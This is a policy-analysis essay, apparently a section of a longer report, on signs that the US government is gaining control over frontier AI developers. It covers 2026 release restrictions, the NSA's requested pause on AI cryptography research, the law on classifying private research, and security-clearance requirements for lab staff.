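There may have been other cases that were not made public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December 2026 reposted by the LessWrong user interstice, describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like "a secret regulatory regime". The article says that the NSA occasionally slows such models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, not to the NSA in particular.

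That would be strong evidence if the details were known, but the article does not name the models or their developers, give dates, or say whether the developers objected. The "several" models might include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the article adds little. A developer that drops a model after officials point out a danger may also have been persuaded rather than forced. Still, the article is a reason not to be reassured by the lack of public disputes after July.

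Axios also reports that the administration asked developers to pause work that might help break encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. If some continued this research without consequences, the government had less control over research than over releases.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration was by then setting the standards models must meet and deciding who could have them early and when companies could release them to the public. He also argues that, after what had happened to Anthropic, any later request carried an implicit threat. The framework the June order called for was reportedly ready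 in early August, but the administration declined to publish it.

Conner worries partly about favouritism. With no public rules, officials could let one political party's organization use a new model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor launches. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, has a related fear that when official approval is the only thing keeping a developer from earning revenue, an administration can demand concessions for it, and later demands might have nothing to do with safety. People on the right had made the licensing argument too. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was already describing the voluntary testing scheme as involuntary preapproval.

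In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed what the unpublished framework left unclear, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Those gaps matter for defining the signpost because outsiders cannot treat the framework as a set of general rules known in advance, whatever it contains.

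The administration's supporters can point out that, under the order, the framework is voluntary and no licence is required, as the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stresses in its summary. The directive against Anthropic did not rest on the order. It concerned one company and one reported flaw, and it ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had a fix. On this view, the directive was roughly like a government recall of a car with faulty brakes, which does not mean that the state designs cars.

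The comparison fits the directive taken alone. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because nobody had publicly identified a fault in that model, and OpenAI held it back before launch at the government's request. Even if a request is worded as voluntary, it is meaningfully voluntary only if a developer can refuse it without suffering for it. The only developer known to have refused, on Sacks's account, had its models offline within days.

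### One reversed order, or a habit of asking

The suspension of Fable 5 proves that the government could override a developer's choice once, but it is much weaker evidence of a lasting shift in control. Governments sometimes intervene in an emergency and then step back, so an event like this is quite likely even when no such shift is under way. As a rough guess, its likelihood ratio is nearer 2 than 10.

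Revenge is another possible explanation. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If officials were mainly retaliating, the episode would show that one company was in trouble with the government, not that the state had taken control of releases. The limits on GPT-5.6 make this explanation less likely, since OpenAI was not in a comparable fight with the administration.

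Developers' later actions are better evidence. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to act in June, and Anthropic refused until it was ordered to. Two weeks later, a request to OpenAI was enough. As Bachrach and Baratz's reasoning about sanctions would suggest, Anthropic's punishment may have made that request harder to refuse. If developers now routinely clear their launches with officials, the government may never need another directive, and outsiders could learn nothing about its control from the absence of directives.

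But a developer's habit of asking the government before a release is also ambiguous, because the developer may agree with the officials. OpenAI's executives may share their fear of hacking, and Anthropic has said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The most useful cases are therefore ones where a developer gives up something it had said it wanted, as Altman did, or launches a model despite an official objection. If a developer launched despite an objection and nothing happened to it, that would be good evidence that the decision still lay with the company.

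The two June cases should not count as independent evidence either, because they came two weeks apart, under the same officials, and both grew out of alarm about the hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. A restriction on a later model for a different reason would add more evidence than the second June restriction did.

The one-year rule for dating a transfer would put the date at 12 June 2026, and nobody could confirm it before June 2027. The government also has reasons not to repeat the directive, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. On the evidence up to December, Washington probably has a say over when the most capable American models reach the public, at least where hacking is the concern, but it is too early to call this permanent.

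### The courts and Congress

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal-technology platform on Fable 5, sued the government over the directive in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under export law, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department dropped the licence requirement a week later, which probably removed most of the reason for the suit. American courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order has gone, unless the government seems likely to do the same thing again. A judge might therefore have to consider how likely a similar order is, which also matters to anyone watching for this signpost. Without a ruling against it, the department could try the same kind of letter again.

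Several bills in Congress would give the government a firmer legal basis for controlling releases. Conner named two early ones, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and wanted any power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and court review. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, there were three major proposals by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on this point by requiring approval before the release of any advanced model. None had become law.

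A law of that kind would openly give the state part of the decision over which models are released. It could also leave the president with less freedom than in June 2026 if officials had to publish their standards, give reasons for refusing a release, and defend the refusal in court.

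## Classified AI research

A developer has usually spent months finding out what a model can do before officials consider whether it may go on sale, and a government can try to control that knowledge too. The signpost here is that a government makes a developer's own research findings secret. A finding might be a training method, a way of breaking a cipher, or a measurement of how well a model designs viruses. The company paid for the work and would be free to publish it without the government's decision.

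One test of whether the state controls an unpublished finding is what would happen if the company decided to publish it. If the company would face nothing worse than an annoyed official, the finding is confidential but not under state control. If its researchers would risk prosecution, the state controls the finding. In between, executives may keep quiet because they fear for their next launch. This is also state power by Dahl's definition, but outsiders will find it much harder to establish.

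### Secrets that do not count

Intelligence agencies and armed forces run commercial models on classified networks. Their prompts and the models' outputs are secret, but the developers' research is not, so these deployments alone are not a sign that AI research is becoming classified.

Officials also run classified tests. If the NSA writes secret exercises to measure how well a model hacks, the exercises and the scores belong to the government. The developer can still run its own tests and publish those results. But once officials tell the developer the model's score, employees who receive it have to keep it secret, and any company report that reveals it becomes classified too.

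Trade secrecy is the most common practice that resembles classification. Several years ago, frontier developers stopped describing how they build their best models, mainly because of competitors. But a company can disclose its own trade secrets whenever it likes, which it can't do with classified research.

Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software normally withhold the details until somebody has fixed the flaw, and they often tell a government agency first. A developer that does this is following an old professional custom, even if an official also asked it to.

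### How American law could reach private research

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most American classification. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall under one of several listed subjects, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The subjects include cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security, so they would cover plenty of AI research, but the ownership condition is an obstacle to classifying private work. President Carter's 1978 order stated that officials could not classify the product of private research unless it drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order lacks that sentence but keeps the condition about ownership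 or control.

A developer can still bring its own work within reach of the order. Research done under a government contract can be classified because it is produced for the government. If a company gives the NSA a privately funded finding that a cipher is weak, the agency can mark its copy secret, but that does not obviously oblige the company to hide the original. If the agency replies with classified information about which military systems depend on the cipher, the company has to keep that information out of anything it publishes, and may have trouble separating it from the original finding.

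Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone works it out, even if the government doesn't own it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A new bomb design produced by an AI model on a private company's computers would presumably be born secret. The act covers only the nuclear field, so Congress would need to pass a new law to treat other AI research this way.

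Critics would object that any such law is a prior restraint, a government order that stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The born-secret rule has had one serious test. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its writer had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

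The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research, but only through the patent office. If a defence agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the patent rights and go to prison. The free-speech objection is somewhat weaker here, because the inventor asked the government for a benefit and can claim compensation. A developer can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and nobody can patent a purely mathematical result.

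The export rules behind the suspension of Fable 5 also cover technical knowledge, including knowledge for building tools that defeat encryption, so a company may need a licence to show an unpublished attack to a foreign employee. The rules exempt unclassified information that is already public. They also exempt fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, unless they have accepted restrictions on it for commercial or security reasons. A developer that agrees to withhold a result at the NSA's request may therefore lose the exemption and need a licence to discuss the result with its own staff.

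Using export rules to block publication altogether would be hard to defend. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A trial judge and then an appeals panel found the licensing scheme to be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide, so the precedent is weaker than people sometimes suppose.

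The government can still use contracts to require review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to submit his writing for approval but published a book without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. AI developers who accept classified briefings or contracts can bind themselves in much the same way. Having consented, they would have little basis for a free-speech objection unless they could show that officials had forced them to sign.

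Contracts seem the most likely of these routes for AI, because they require neither a new law nor a patent application, and companies have reasons to agree to them. None of the routes clearly lets the government order a company to stop self-funded work on a mathematical problem.

### From secret tests to a research pause

The first official secrecy around AI in 2026 applied to the US government's own information. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

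A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, relying on the newspaper's account of this instruction, protested in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported a strong role for the NSA but wanted as much of CAISI's research as possible published, because outside researchers build on it. He said the findings CAISI published in September 2025 on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

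The halt does not meet the definition, since CAISI's evaluations are the government's own work, but it makes the signpost harder to detect. If a developer's reports suddenly leave out an ability, an independent public test would be one of the few ways to notice the omission.

In late June the administration was still building its framework for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In early August, officials called in executives from the largest developers and told them that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The administration has not published the finished framework. That does not in itself make any research classified, but it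 means outsiders cannot tell whether the framework obliges developers to hand over findings or keep quiet about them. If it does, the signpost could have occurred in August without outsiders knowing.

In cryptography, secrecy reached the developers' own research. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it relies on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it has an interest in anyone who learns to solve these problems.

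*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

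On 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* revealed that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that any such work was to stay "need-to-know", and that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

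On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA disclosed that American companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that, according to the Times, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

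In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid.

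On 6 December Reuters reported that Google was also among the companies that had paused. Geo News republished the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. The agency would see any significant code-breaking findings first, people doing sensitive work would need security clearances, and commercial customers would find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers.

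The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence by 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI found real weaknesses in cryptography now in use | On the record from both companies, US agencies and a British official |
| The companies consulted the government about disclosure | On the record from both companies |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in the New York Times and Reuters; VandeHei names none |
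| Anthropic paused in October | One unnamed source |
| Google paused in November | Two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI told staff to stop | An internal message that The Information saw; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The NSA wants a small team for future work | Unnamed sources in the New York Times |
| The NSA wants a first look at findings | Two unnamed sources; Reuters could not tell whether it would be compulsory |

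The reports also conflict slightly. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, but VandeHei thought this was unclear. Even so, the request very probably happened. Within four days, three news organizations reported a request from the NSA or the administration, and one executive's internal instruction is consistent with it. The news organizations may share sources, however, so their reports do not amount to three independent confirmations.

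### Whose decision it was

The facts on record do not show that this signpost has been reached. Because publishing a working attack on codes that protect bank transfers would be reckless, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have withheld their methods whatever the NSA wanted. Dahl measures power by how far one party can get another to do something it would not otherwise do, and by that measure the government's power over this choice may have been close to zero.

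The pause is different because researchers who find a flaw commonly delay publishing the details but do not normally stop looking for other flaws. In their statement, the two companies defended the search for flaws on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would be unlikely to argue this if they had chosen the pause freely. One of the sources in the Geo News story complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

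OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to claim the power to decide how such work proceeds and who may see the results. No other public remark comes as close to conceding a right to decide, though this one applies only to encryption. But Altman seems to agree with the government sincerely, like Bachrach and Baratz's soldier, so a case in which a developer wanted to publish and the NSA objected would be more informative.

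If the reports are right, the government obtained something broader than classification. A company can still use a classified finding to protect its own systems, but a pause prevents the finding from being made. The pause is therefore a form of control over what a developer researches, at least on this one subject. It was not a general ban on publishing about cryptography. On 30 November, when the pause had supposedly been in place since October, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods used in post-quantum encryption. It may have finished that research before the pause, or the NSA may not have objected.

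If the company could publish afterwards, the proposed first look would give the state only visibility. Combined with the small team, it could lead to classification. Once that team takes direction or money from the NSA, officials can argue that its results are produced for the government, which Executive Order 13526 requires for classification. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and be barred from reading it, which would clearly meet the definition.

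A developer keeping an attack secret is weak evidence that control is passing to the state. As a rough guess, its likelihood ratio is barely above 1, since developers would do this anyway. A pause in publication at an agency's request might have a ratio of 3. Formal classification of privately funded AI findings would have a ratio nearer 10, because there seem to be few reasons for it other than the state taking over the decision about what to publish.

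### The NSA and the academics, 1977 to 1981

Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all serious cryptography, and they did it in secret. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then devised RSA, an encryption system that later protected much of the internet.

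In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was publishing some of this work, and warned that publication or conference presentations could break arms-export rules. He wrote under his own name, and the NSA denied prompting the letter. It still had some effect. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer was less sure of being able to protect the students. The MIT group delayed sending out copies of its paper for months while lawyers considered the matter.

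The legal threat was weaker than it looked, because Justice Department lawyers had advised the White House in May 1978 that using the export rules to license the publication of privately developed cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

That spring the government had also used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on patent applications by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and by a group of Seattle inventors who had designed a voice scrambler. Davida and the inventors complained publicly, and Davida's university backed him. The government lifted his order within about two months and theirs within about six.

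The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then turned to persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and harmful. Some researchers sent in papers, but the field grew quickly. It had a regular conference at Santa Barbara from 1981 and an international association soon afterwards, and by the 1990s open research was far beyond the NSA's power to contain.

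The two secrecy orders met the signpost's definition because the government imposed secrecy on inventions that belonged to people outside it, and would have punished disclosure. They were false alarms, since no lasting transfer of control followed. It is less clear whether voluntary review was also a false alarm, because some authors may have quietly dropped papers they expected the agency to dislike.

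### Why 2026 might turn out differently

Inman dealt with professors at many universities, whose careers depended on publishing and whose work mostly needed little equipment. In 2026 three companies had most of the American models capable of these discoveries. Officials could stop a large share of the work with a request to three chief executives, who needed official goodwill for their next launch. Davida could complain to the newspapers with his university's support, but an employee of a frontier developer who did the same would probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

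Academics in the 1970s mainly invented new ciphers, and each one they published gave the public more protection. The 2026 findings are weaknesses in systems that people already rely on, so there is a reasonable case for keeping them secret until users have switched to something better.

That justification should eventually expire. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and other organizations will take longer. If the restrictions remain after most important systems have moved, the need to protect users will no longer explain them well. The restrictions would also be a stronger sign that control is passing to states if officials extended them to subjects where nobody has a vulnerable system to repair, such as new training methods.

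The best argument that history will repeat itself is that other countries can do the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is a stronger objection to the policy than to the signpost, because a government can control its own developers even if it fails to keep an idea secret from the world, although the attempt of the 1970s failed at both.

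### What secrecy leaves visible

Outsiders never learn about successful secrecy, so the known cases are mostly those in which someone objected or leaked. They probably understate how often companies comply. Anyone looking for this signpost has to rely on traces that are hard to conceal.

One sign that AI research has been classified is that papers on a subject stop appearing. Physicists abroad noticed when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing in the early 1940s. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results at once, alarming some leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Observers could use that release as a baseline, counting how many later results concern cryptography and comparing them with the company's output in other areas of mathematics. If only the cryptography results stopped,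 competition would be a less likely cause than if the company had stopped publishing altogether.

Publication counts are limited evidence of whether research has become classified. Suppose a developer has averaged four published cryptography results per quarter, and then publishes none. If results came out independently at a steady rate, the probability of an empty quarter would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so the gap would be suspicious. With an average of one per quarter, the probability would be e⁻¹, or about 37%, and an empty quarter would mean very little. Long gaps are more common than this formula predicts because developers also release results in batches. Publication also lags behind research, so counts reflect earlier work. For example, a count of Anthropic's papers on 30 November would have suggested that its cryptography work was flourishing.

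Withdrawn papers are a rarer but stronger sign that research has been classified. A talk may disappear from a conference programme, or authors may take down a paper without citing an error. An observer would still have to rule out a dispute over credit, or a mistake the authors would rather not discuss.

Developers also publish reports on what each new model can do. If a company reports testing several models in a row for a dangerous ability and then omits that test without explanation, a government may have asked it to, but the model may also have scored poorly, or the company may have decided the test had become too easy. A statement that the company withheld results at a government's request would be far better evidence, and developers could agree in advance to include one whenever it applies.

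Another possible sign is a model's refusal to analyse a cipher, which anybody can test. But OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that they are strengthening such safeguards, so a refusal alone will not show whether the developer or a government wanted it.

Rumours preceded the December disclosures. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague posts by employees, claims from researchers that they had seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. But some of the rumours were wrong. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) suspects that much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had guessed that the companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells".

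Costly actions are harder to misread. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace their own encryption, then moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027. Even without the joint statement, such a sudden and expensive change would have suggested that they knew something they were not publishing, though it would not have shown whether the government had told them to keep it secret.

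## Clearance requirements for laboratory staff

One signpost is that people need government approval to do a developer's ordinary frontier research, such as designing a training run or testing an unreleased model. A government may be able to decide who does this research even if it has no clear power to stop it. In the United States, the approval would probably be a security clearance, a finding that a person may be given classified information. The requirement could come from a law or from a contract that lets a developer staff its main research only with people the government has approved.

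The word "ordinary" excludes many routine cases. Any developer that runs its models on a classified military network needs some cleared engineers to install and repair them. If an engineer loses clearance, the company can move them to other work. The signpost has appeared only if an unapproved researcher can no longer work on the developer's next model.

### Vetting that leaves the company in charge

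Developers already investigate their own staff, with help from people hired from the intelligence agencies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The threat of infiltration seems real, since Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more.

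The company chose these former officials and can dismiss them, though some may stay loyal to their old agencies and give those agencies a way into the company. Their hiring would be better evidence of state control if the government had to approve the appointments.

Government help with vetting resembles a clearance requirement more closely, but companies can decline it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI, and listed help with personnel vetting among the possible services.

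Khawam and Schnabel argued for such help in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security in July. They want developers to keep making the decisions themselves, but to match the depth of each check to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would be asked about regular travel to certain countries and continuing ties there. The few who could move raw model weights would undergo something close to a clearance investigation.

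One obstacle is a Californian law that requires employers who use outside investigators to tell the employee what the inquiry covers and to provide the report on request. This is a problem when the report concerns suspected spying. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would solve the legal problem, but a company that receives a recommendation without reasons has little basis for rejecting it. If developers followed every recommendation, officials would in effect be choosing their staff, even though the scheme is voluntary.

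### How people and companies get cleared

USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* notes that a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor every clearance application. The job also has to require access to classified information. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Officials called adjudicators then decide whether the applicant is an acceptable risk.

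Clearance holders can see a piece of classified information at their level only if their job requires it, a condition called "need to know". After approval, automated checks of holders' criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as they stay in the system.

In September ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published DCSA's latest average clearance times for people in industry. They show that the decision now takes longer than the investigation.

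| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) puts the totals earlier in the year at 156 and 227 days. But those figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases, so the comparison does not show that the process has slowed by that much.

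The company also needs a clearance before it can take on classified work, and the government checks its premises, senior managers and owners. The manager in overall charge must have a personal clearance, so officials could in principle make a chief executive's position untenable by denying it. If foreign investors could influence the company, it has to reduce that influence. For a small foreign stake, a formal board resolution may be enough. A foreign owner with control may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens approved by the government. The rules on foreign ownership matter for AI because developers raise money all over the world. SoftBank of Japan, for example, is among OpenAI's largest investors.

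### Power over one person at a time

A clearance rule would let officials remove a particular scientist without banning a project or giving the company an order. In 1953 the US Navy revoked the clearance of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a defence contractor, because of alleged communist associations. The company had no complaint about his work but could not use him without a clearance, and he ended up working as an architectural draftsman.

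Greene sued, and in 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had no authorization to end his career without letting him confront the witnesses against him. Contractors' employees have had a right to a hearing since 1960, with some exceptions. But in 1988, in Department of the Navy v. Egan, the court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders should generally not second-guess the judgment behind a refusal.

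The government can also use clearances to punish a company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted his claims about fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also ordered clearances suspended at organizations linked to Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company within days. SentinelOne said it had fewer than ten cleared employees and expected no material effect on its business. Such an order would do more harm to a developer whose whole research staff needed clearances.

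The courts offer some protection. In 2025 federal trial judges struck down presidential orders against several law firms that, among other measures, suspended their employees' clearances. The judges ruled that the orders punished the firms for their speech and their clients. The government appealed. That motive is much harder to prove when officials refuse a clearance to one researcher and keep their reasons secret.

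### Foreign researchers

Only American citizens are eligible for security clearances. The government can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to some classified information, but not at the Top Secret level. Requiring clearances for frontier research would therefore exclude the large part of the workforce who are not citizens, regardless of what background checks on them found.

The share of laboratory staff that clearance requirements would shut out is uncertain. Khawam and Schnabel report that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Most doctorate-holding AI specialists in the country were born abroad, according to IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). Neither figure measures citizenship,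 and naturalized citizens can get clearances, so the share shut out would be smaller than 70%. The developers do not publish their own numbers.

A government can badly misjudge whom to exclude. In 1950 American officials withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. After five years under restrictions, he left for China, where he led its missile development.

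The current administration's policy on foreign staff has been inconsistent. According to Khawam and Schnabel, who cite The Information, some officials wanted to bar foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's directive briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. Then in August, a White House strategy promised to attract and retain the best foreign talent in fields important to national security, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026). That promise makes a sweeping clearance rule less likely for now.

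China has mostly tried to keep its researchers at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid non-urgent trips to the United States and to brief the authorities when they returned. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Travel limits do not meet the definition, because researchers can still work without anyone's approval, but they give officials leverage over individuals. American clearances give officials a milder form of this leverage, since holders must report private trips abroad.

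### The NSA's proposal of December 2026

The NSA's proposed rules for cryptography research, which Reuters disclosed on 6 December, might require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work of this kind. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources for the story, which The Jerusalem Post also ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

Reuters could not find out whether the NSA wanted a formal requirement, how the government would impose or enforce one, which agency would police it, or how widely it would apply. Some retellings sound more definite. For example, Wheatley (2026) writes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency intends to require clearances, while Reuters reported only that it was considering them.

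Requiring clearances for laboratory staff would be legally difficult, because a clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, and a company's own mathematics is normally unclassified. Contractors are supposed to request clearances only for employees who need them for classified work. The NSA would therefore need a legal route such as a contract, an export licence or a new law, much as it would to classify private research. An agreement with the companies again seems the most likely, and outsiders might never see its text.

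The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, according to Reuters, and this would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. Experts who spoke to Reuters doubted that it could work. Developers have research teams in many countries, so some foreign employees might have to abandon work they had begun. Christopher Soghoian also pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a decision reflects the NSA's interest in breaking codes or its interest in protecting them.

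So far this is a proposal about one subject, and it does not meet the definition. If the NSA enforced it, the state would control who does cryptography research at these companies, while the rest of their research would stay open to anyone they hired.

### One team, or everyone near the weights

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 research staff and that 40% of them are not American citizens, with the same share in every group. The first rule covers only a 30-person cryptography team. The second covers everyone who can reach the model weights, so its effect depends on what "reach" means. If it means running experiments directly on the weights, the rule might cover 800 people. If it means copying the files, the company might get the number down to 50 by making everyone else work through a system that runs the model without releasing the weights.

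| | Cryptography team | Can experiment on the weights | Can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 30 | 800 | 50 |
| Citizens who must apply | 18 | 480 | 30 |
| Non-citizens shut out | 12 | 320 | 20 |
| Non-citizens shut out, as a share of all staff | 1.2% | 32% | 2% |
| Citizens' work lost if all wait 243 days | 12 person-years | 320 person-years | 20 person-years |

The last row is a worst case because about 80% of people going through government vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. However, the council's data are patchy, and officials might be less willing to grant early access to model weights. If preliminary approval took 60 days, the 480 citizens would lose about 79 person-years. Preliminary approval would not help the 320 non-citizens.

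The rule about copying the weights looks like protection against theft. Few employees need to copy them, a careful company would restrict copying anyway, and the 20 foreigners affected could keep designing and testing models. By Dahl's measure, the state would gain little power over the developer.

The rule covering 800 people would show a transfer of control. The company could no longer decide who builds its next model, and it could lose a research director because an adjudicator objected to the director's foreign relatives. Officials could also threaten to deny clearances during unrelated disputes with the company. Refusing even 5% of the citizens would exclude 24 people, and the effect would depend greatly on who they were.

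A broad clearance rule would give the state the final say over staff even if its defenders only want to stop spies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision, and many officials would probably agree after a serious theft. If the rule is sincerely meant to stop spies, it is weaker evidence that the state is also taking over decisions about training or customers.

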